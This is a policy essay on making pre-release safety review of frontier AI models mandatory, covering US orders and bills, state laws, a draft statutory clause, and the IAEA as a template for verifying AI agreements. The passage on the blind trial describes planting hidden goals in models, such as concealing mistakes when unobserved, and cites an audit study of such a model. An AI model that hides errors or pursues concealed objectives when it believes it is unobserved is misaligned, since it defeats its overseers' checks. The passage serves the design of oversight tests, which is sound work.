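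The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Some of the 11 zeros went to companies that largely don't build their own models. Still, Wang and colleagues identify a real flaw in the design. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, so two years later outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had done the work in private or not at all.

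A developer can also change its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rulebook, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A single company can reasonably worry about falling behind, but this means the promise no longer holds when competition is closest, which is also when the public would most want it to. A law covering every developer selling in the United States would remove most of this problem, at least among those developers.

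New voluntary texts are still appearing. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies launched a set of AI principles with King Charles at Buckingham Palace. The National reports that the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system. 李 relays a cynical view from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

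### The orders of May and June

The US government's attempt at a voluntary review began with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign on 21 May. Under the full draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

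Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). He said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning.

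Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a very similar order without one. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cuts the maximum access period from 90 days to 30 and keeps the licensing clause word for word. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also formally names the commerce secretary as one of the officials to consult.

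Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. With 90 days to review each one, the government could have had all six under review at once, compared with about two at a time under the shorter 30-day window.

The order's 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners, although several summaries say they end at its public release. If those partners then had the model for two weeks, the government could have had it for six weeks before the public did. Hassabis's 30 days end at release, so a developer that followed both schemes might have to submit the same model on two dates.

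The clause on licensing is also weaker than it looks, because it limits only what one section of the order authorises. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and officials can still use powers they already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

The order has two serious gaps as a trial run for mandatory review. It covers only cyber abilities, so it can't show whether tests for biological risks or deception work. The NSA's tests are also classified, so the voluntary phase might succeed without the public seeing any evidence that it did. Congress could ask for a classified briefing, but a start-up that had to pass the tests would have to trust the government's claim that they work.

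### The fear that voluntary review won't stay voluntary

Sacks had seen the clause against licensing but still worried that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, and he told the president so in May. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such schemes are voluntary even at the start. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), he refers to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Thierer expects open-ended orders to give officials more ways to control how developers build and use AI, including what models may say. Senator Sanders, by contrast, complains in the same article that the June order is voluntary and does almost nothing.

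Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, but argue that the government will want access to powerful models either way. Without a settled procedure, they say, it will get access through private arrangements that differ from case to case, and will improvise under pressure after a serious AI-driven attack. The freeze on Fable and Mythos came seventeen days after they wrote this on 26 May, and was improvised in much the way they had feared.

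A voluntary scheme can also become partly binding without a new law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that commitments like the White House accord can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. In a negligence case, a court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when six of its competitors had agreed to hire one. In September the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

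Under Hassabis's plan, the voluntary tests are explicitly meant to become compulsory, as Sacks predicts. A developer that joins in the first year can therefore hardly complain of being tricked, but it can reasonably complain if it doesn't know under what conditions the change would happen. A developer that dislikes mandatory review also has a reason to keep the voluntary tests weak, or at least unproven. Publishing the conditions in advance would help with the complaint, and careful drafting could reduce that incentive.

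### The route through the states

If Congress does nothing, states can make parts of the system mandatory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Lehane lists their essential elements as a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California's law introduced the framework, New York's mostly follows it, and Illinois added independent checks of what developers disclose.

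The details still differ. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Massachusetts is considering audits too. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers that he withdrew earlier this year, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

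Under OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", states copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. The strategy seems to be working for disclosure, but it doesn't lead to mandatory review. None of Lehane's three elements requires a model to pass a test before release, and he thinks federal experts, not states, should carry out highly technical reviews.

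A state that lacks the expertise to write its own tests could require developers to pass the standards body's, much as states adopt building codes written by private organisations. A California law might be enough on its own, because few developers would give up that market. The administration would probably fight such a law. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

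The technology industry's main complaint is the number of different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a federal law overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster, so the figure deserves little weight. The bill count is also a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers, since it covers AI bills of every kind.

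### Bills before Congress

The House bill closest to a national framework is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. They would have to report incidents, assess their models' safety continuously and hire independent auditors. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to stop a developer from building, releasing or internally using a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

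That power would be useful in a crisis, but the bill would let a developer release its model unless the secretary found an imminent danger, whereas in Hassabis's later phase the developer couldn't release it until it had passed review. The difference matters most for a model that nobody has tested properly, because the secretary would have no findings to act on.

The two sponsors now disagree about how far to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report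 that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so Trahan's version probably has the better chance in the new Congress.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with models already in use. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator sells access to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

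Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to customers. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

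Neither bill would make a developer pass a test before release. Senator Mark Warner's planned SAFE AI Act comes closer, because it would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. OpenAI wants Congress to act before it adjourns. This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

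### An example clause

Whichever bill Congress uses, it could include a clause that answers the questions Hassabis left open. Suppose the law passes by July 2027 and the body has begun voluntary reviews by then. The clause could read:

1. By 1 July 2028, the Secretary of Commerce shall decide whether the body met all of these criteria in the 12 months to 31 March 2028, and shall publish the evidence:
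   - It completed at least 12 reviews, of models from at least three developers.
   - It finished at least 90% of them within 30 days, leaving out any days it spent waiting for the developer.
   - A second team repeated 100 randomly chosen tests and reached the same result in at least 90.
   - In a blind trial, it caught at least 17 of 20 models with a planted danger and wrongly failed no more than two of 20 without one.
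2. If the body met the criteria, then from 1 October 2028 no developer may release a covered model in the United States until the model has passed review.
3. If it did not, then from the same date developers must submit covered models and publish the body's findings, but may release the models whatever the result. The Secretary shall decide again every six months.
4. If the Secretary makes no decision by 1 July 2028, paragraph 2 takes effect on 1 January 2029.

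The blind trial is the criterion that comes closest to measuring effectiveness. An outside laboratory would train some ordinary models to misbehave in particular situations, for example by hiding a mistake when nobody seems to be checking. It would then mix them with unaltered models and see which models the testers failed.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, as described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. This suggests that a trial is feasible and that the result depends heavily on how much access the testers get.

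With 20 altered models, luck has a modest effect on the result. A body that catches 90% of such models on average would catch at least 17 of the 20 about 87% of the time, while one that catches 60% would do so less than 2% of the time. A mediocre body that catches 75% would still have a 23% chance, so Congress might prefer 40 altered models if it could afford them. A bigger weakness is that a planted danger may be easier to find than one that develops by accident in a much more capable model. Failing the trial is therefore stronger evidence about a protocol than passing it.

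The automatic start in paragraph 4 is the most controversial part, because it could force developers to pass a test that nobody has shown to work. But if the weaker rule in paragraph 3 took effect instead, a secretary who disliked binding review could avoid it by doing nothing. Congress used a similarly harsh default in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency until May 1990 to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned from landfill any waste without a standard by then. The agency issued the last group of standards in time, and the companies that produced the waste had good reason to want it to meet the deadline.

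### How to stall it

A developer's easiest tactic would be to stop submitting models. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the voluntary phase and any one of them left, the body would miss the three-developer minimum. That developer would avoid a binding test for at least six months, but paragraph 3 would still require it to submit its models from October 2028, and the body could then collect the reviews it needed.

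Slow answers from developers can also distort the record. With only 12 reviews, two late ones would be enough to miss the 90% target, so the clause excludes days spent waiting for the developer. The two sides may then disagree about who was waiting for whom, but a shared log of requests and replies would settle most of these disputes.

A developer could also rush out a half-tested model in September 2028 to avoid the new rule, which would be worse for safety than having no deadline. The law could address this by requiring models already on sale to pass review within six months. That wouldn't help with open-weight models, so Congress might make the requirement for them start on the day the secretary decides, without the three-month gap.

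The developer would probably sue next. It could argue that the secretary had misread the evidence and ask a judge to suspend the requirement during the case, which could take a year or more. Congress could send such cases straight to an appeals court and require a quick decision. Numerical criteria would help here too, since a judge can check whether the body caught 17 models much more easily than whether its protocol is "robust".

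The government has a simpler way to prevent the automatic start. The president could tell the secretary to find that the body had failed, perhaps after a call from a technology executive like those Trump took before the May order and before the August draft stalled. The secretary could repeat that finding every six months, and the automatic start would never be triggered. To make this harder, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could choose the laboratory for the blind trial and publish the results itself. A secretary who failed a body that had met its numerical targets would then have to explain why in public.

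Officials could also narrow the law by changing its definitions. A September order directed the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, and to assess whether that definition should replace the existing one for artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can make that change, but that the change could alter which products many laws cover. The clause should therefore define covered models itself rather than borrow a definition from another law.

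Congress can always move the date, or let an agency move it. In 2005 it passed the REAL ID Act, which set security standards for driving licences used to board domestic flights, with a deadline of May 2008. The states weren't ready, and one administration after another postponed enforcement. Airports began enforcing the rule in May 2025, 17 years late. Officials faced few consequences for missing the deadline, and meeting it would have meant turning voters away at the airport. An AI deadline would come under similar pressure if a popular model were still unreviewed when the rule took effect.

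## How the IAEA works and how far the comparison holds

An American law can make review mandatory for developers that sell in the United States, but it can't give inspectors access to data centres in other countries. The IAEA has been inspecting countries' nuclear plants for more than 60 years, so it is a natural model for an international AI body. But many people who cite it seem to imagine a stronger agency than the one that exists.

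### The bargain of 1953

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The Soviet Union and Britain had both built nuclear weapons by then, so American secrecy had failed. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. In return, a country receiving help would promise not to use the help for any military purpose and would let inspectors check. The agency opened in 1957.

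The IAEA's Statute still reflects this origin. It lets the agency inspect projects it has assisted, and anything else the countries concerned ask it to inspect, but gives it no general right to enter a country's nuclear plants. Most of today's inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, 13 years after the agency was founded. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.

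The shared stock of material stayed small because the United States and others preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly. In the 1950s, for example, Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised peaceful use, but there were no inspections, and it made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

Altman's forum would also offer technology in return for following rules, and AI suits this bargain better than nuclear technology in one respect. Canada couldn't take its reactor back, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. This advantage disappears if the model is open-weight or the customer has already distilled it.

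### The Board, the budget and the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 of them with the countries that have the most advanced nuclear technology, in the world or in their region. The member states together elect the other 22. No country has a veto. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats to the United States and China, but countries without a frontier developer would hold most of the votes.

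Governments fund the IAEA on a scale adapted from the UN's. The agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed a total of about €439 million for 2026, counting a dollar as a euro, with a base rate of 25% for the largest payer, the United States. About €172 million of this was for nuclear verification, or roughly $194 million at $1.15 to the euro. That is close to the $200 million a year estimated earlier for an AI standards body. The agency's roughly 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

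Members have a legal duty to pay, but many pay late. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union complained in a statement to the Board that month that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The Korea Times reports that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, have both increasingly paid late. A country loses its vote only when its debt reaches two full years of contributions, so a large contributor can cause a funding crisis long before it faces a penalty.

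The organisation that inspects chemical weapons has the same problem. It was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget in November, and by October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The organisation had already used up its €8 million reserve. An international AI body would need a large reserve even more than a domestic one, because no court can force a government to pay its dues.

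If inspectors find a violation, they tell the director general, who informs the Board. The Board asks the country to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material it has supplied, or suspend the country's privileges as a member. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply.

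The Board used this procedure against Iran on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate in a long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board had formally found Iran in breach 15 months earlier. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action in the Security Council. The United States also has a veto, so an AI body that relied on the Security Council for enforcement could do very little about an American or Chinese developer.

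### What the IAEA doesn't do

The IAEA cannot license nuclear reactors or shut down dangerous ones, which only national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do. The IAEA writes safety standards, but under its Statute they apply only to the agency's own operations, to projects it assists, and to countries that ask for them. Many governments copy the standards into their own laws. Others invite IAEA experts to review a plant but can ignore their advice.

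The IAEA's safety standards are meant to prevent accidents, while its safeguards are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The standards are generally voluntary, but the safeguards are compulsory for any country that has signed an agreement to accept them. Lehane, of OpenAI, seems to have confused the two similar terms in May, when he described the IAEA as setting safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

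A body that set mandatory safety standards for every AI developer in the world would have a power that the IAEA has never had over reactors. The nuclear precedent better supports a narrower rule, such as a ban on training very large models in secret.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

A country that accepts nuclear safeguards starts by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it. Plant operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out, and the government sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the actual stock. They count containers, weigh and measure some of them, and send samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

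Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material would matter. The IAEA therefore defines a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. The amount is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or slightly more than ten significant quantities.

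Inspectors can check a sample instead of measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. If a thief steals 8 kg by emptying eight cans, inspectors who open 50 cans at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. The thief could instead take 40 grams from every can, so inspectors also have to measure some cans very precisely.

The method works less well where material flows through a plant as liquid or powder. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out a theft. The IAEA has therefore installed cameras and instruments that monitor the process.

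When the figures don't match, inspectors measure again, ask for an explanation and may request access to other places. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples showed it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. The inspectors had detected the false declaration, but nobody made North Korea open the sites, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

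The system also depends on access. In a June 2026 statement (IAEA, 2026), Grossi said his inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed Iranian plants for almost a year and had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there. Once the seals and cameras stop working, inspectors have to find and measure all the material again instead of relying on the old figures, and some of it may have moved.

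### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors visited about twice a year, correctly counted the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and found no violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had spent years on a secret weapons programme, with material it had not declared. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

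The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A country that signs it has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for tiny particles of uranium, which may remain for years. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force. It is voluntary, though, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

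An AI inspectorate that examined only the models developers submitted would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. It would also need to know about unreleased models and large groups of undeclared chips. As under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could start further up the supply chain. This part of the comparison holds up well because very few companies can manufacture the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin with those companies' sales records.

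### Chips, copies and abilities

Chips are the closest thing to uranium that an AI inspectorate could count, because they are physical and a developer needs a lot of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips would use around 45 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to hide from the electricity company.

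This "significant quantity" of chips would shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, 4,000 chips could do the same job two years later. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its figure for decades, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, and soon it would be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

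Chips are also weaker evidence of their owner's intentions than enriched uranium is. A country has very few innocent reasons to hold uranium enriched to 90%, while a company with 32,000 chips may just be renting them to customers. The inspectorate would have to find out what the chips were being used for. A developer could also do some dangerous things with far fewer chips, such as training the safety restrictions out of an existing model.

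Counting copies of a model's weights is close to useless. An inspector can notice that plutonium is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Counting makes no sense once an open-weight model is on thousands of computers.

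Inspectors of AI models can only test for abilities, and the results are easier to dispute than the weight of a plutonium sample. A government whose model failed would have a scientific excuse for rejecting the result.

### Who gets inspected, and what inspectors see

The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which have to get plant operators to cooperate. An AI body would also need government backing, because most frontier developers are private companies and few would admit foreign inspectors unless a law required it.

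The more serious difference is which countries the IAEA inspects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. These states let inspectors into only the civilian plants they choose to offer. Most inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so a system that largely exempted those two countries would have little left to inspect.

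Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent for that problem. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side accepted this because it got the same rights in return. The inspectors were also checking for large missiles leaving through a gate, which are much easier to see than a training run.

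Secrecy complicates both nuclear and AI inspections. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets, and governments can have their own officials accompany inspectors. Inspectors at an enrichment plant don't need to learn how the machines work to measure the uranium and check that nobody has changed the pipes. An AI inspector has more trouble avoiding secrets, because the evidence that a training run broke a rule is in the code, the data or the weights. A developer might let an inspector check electricity use and chip numbers but not see the training data.

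### "Something like an IAEA", 2023 to 2026

OpenAI popularized the comparison in May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues wrote in a blog post that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence (quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). For projects above a certain level of ability or computing, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how far a developer could deploy a model. The IAEA can inspect, but it can't limit how many reactors a country builds or how it runs them, so OpenAI was asking for something closer to an international FAA.

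Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as wanting the body to be able to "rapidly respond to change". The IAEA has been slow to change. The Additional Protocol came about six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and each country then had to decide whether to sign it. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

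By May 2026 OpenAI's Lehane had suggested that the United States could begin by connecting CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up, in a body that might include China. Claims Journal noted that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. In July Altman proposed his forum, with its offer of access. The main passage of his article omits the compulsory inspections and deployment limits proposed in 2023, so the proposal had moved away from the IAEA's inspections and closer to Eisenhower's original offer.

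Altman argues, according to SiliconANGLE's summary, that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before, and that the IAEA did its work even while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. This is true, but the IAEA had no authority over those arsenals. In the agency's first 30 years, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 6,000 to about 70,000. If the main worry is a race between the leading AI developers, the IAEA is a poor example of how to stop one.

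The IAEA has done better at keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The agency deserves some credit, but it's hard to say how much, because American military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from pursuing them.

### Research on verifying an AI agreement

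*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of an "IAEA for AI" among four possible institutions: an expert commission to establish the facts, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a joint project for safety research. Altman's forum would do most of the work of the first three. Combining these jobs could create a conflict of interest, since a body that wants to spread a technology has a reason to play down its risks. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

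Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues preferred civil aviation as a model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, without inspecting the developers itself. Participating countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. This solves the problem of getting inspectors admitted, but the import ban would be very difficult to apply, because a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a car.

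The technical research focuses mostly on chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from, and recompute part of that run to check that the records were genuine. They could do this on machines that both sides trusted, so the weights never left the developer's control.

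The statistics are like those for the plutonium cans. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who check 30 chips at random have a 96% chance of picking at least one that took part. This works only if the fingerprints can't be faked and the inspectors have a complete list of chips. A company that smuggled in 10,000 unregistered chips would pass every inspection, as Iraq passed its nuclear inspections.

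In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) plan for some of these methods to fail by setting out six largely independent layers of checks. The layers include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers still have to build or properly test much of the technology. Protecting whistleblowers is probably the best place to start because it requires no new chips.

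Some rules are much easier to verify than others. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was doing a large run, which is far simpler than judging whether a finished model is safe, as the standards body would have to do. But the agreement would ban nearly everything that frontier developers now do, and owners would have to register a huge number of small clusters.

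The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments can't stop AI from spreading, and that a policy which depends on stopping it leaves everyone exposed when it fails. They would put the effort into defences, such as finding and fixing software flaws faster. The cyber abilities of open-weight models lag only briefly behind those of the leading models, which partly supports their argument. Even perfect inspection of the leading developers might delay the spread of these abilities by only six or seven months, whereas nuclear inspections have helped to delay some weapons programmes for decades. Still, six months would be useful to a hospital or a bank that needed to repair its systems, and governments could fund both inspections and defences.

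### The IAEA beside FINRA

Altman and Hassabis chose templates that do quite different work.

| | IAEA | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 countries | More than 3,000 US brokers |
| Source of its powers | Its Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements with each country | US law, under the SEC |
| Who pays | Governments, often late | The brokers, through compulsory fees |
| What it checks | Whether nuclear material is where the country says it is | Whether brokers follow the rules |
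| Strongest sanction | A report to the Security Council | Expulsion from the industry, which the SEC can review |
| Leaving | A country can quit the treaty with three months' notice | A broker has to stop selling securities to the public |

A body like FINRA can examine and punish companies, but only under one country's laws, while the IAEA works across borders but has little power to punish. An AI oversight system could combine the two, with a national body in each country to test models and inspect developers, and a small international agency to check that the national bodies do this properly. The IAEA already relies on governments to keep the initial accounts of their nuclear material, so this division of work is one of the parts of its design that transfer best to AI.

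Lehane's idea of linking CAISI with other institutes could grow into such an arrangement. The institutes could begin by repeating a random sample of one another's tests and sharing incident reports, neither of which needs a treaty. This would show which countries had weak or careless testers. It would help much less against a government hiding its own project, because its national body would probably be helping to hide it.

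## Bringing other countries into a US-led body

A US standards body could reach other countries in three ways. It could test every frontier model sold in the United States and count on developers to follow its rules everywhere to keep access to that market. Governments could form a club whose members accept one another's test results. Or they could sign a treaty that creates an organisation with its own staff and powers, as they did for nuclear energy.

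### What each route asks of governments

The market route requires no action from foreign governments. A developer that has made a model safe enough for American customers has little reason to build a riskier version for Norway, so Norwegians would usually get the tested model too. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect". This route also suits the Trump administration, which prefers to set de facto standards by spreading American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But Norway would have no right to see the test report, and a developer could switch off some safeguards for Norwegian customers without breaking an American rule.

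Each government in a club needs a competent tester, a law that lets it share confidential results, and some trust in the other members. This can take a long time, as it did in medicine. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement didn't work in practice until they rewrote it in 2017. The FDA finished assessing the EU's national inspectorates in July 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

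Countries already cooperate on AI testing through a network of government AI institutes founded in 2024, which has run joint tests, including one that covered ten languages. The US is less ready for this kind of cooperation. The June executive order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of its voluntary reviews, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, find it unclear whether those reviews will connect with CAISI's testing. That connection matters because a foreign institute can exchange results with CAISI but can hardly check the NSA's classified tests.

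A treaty organisation requires the most from governments, which have to ratify the treaty, pay annual dues and admit inspectors. In the United States, ratification requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting.

### Access to models as leverage

Altman's forum would offer models to countries and companies that follow the rules. Semafor reports that after the G7 lunch on 17 June, Lehane told reporters he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Access was a pressing question then, five days after the freeze on Fable and Mythos.

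The United States already uses access to its aviation market as leverage. Since 1992 the FAA has rated whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexico changed its aviation law, strengthened its regulator and got its rating back in September 2023. The pressure seems to have worked, but it took about 28 months, during which American airlines were free to add flights to Mexico.

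The FAA could pressure Mexico because Mexican airlines wanted to sell in the United States. Most countries have no frontier AI developer whose access to the US market could be restricted. To pressure them, the United States would have to withhold its own models, which would also reduce American companies' sales.

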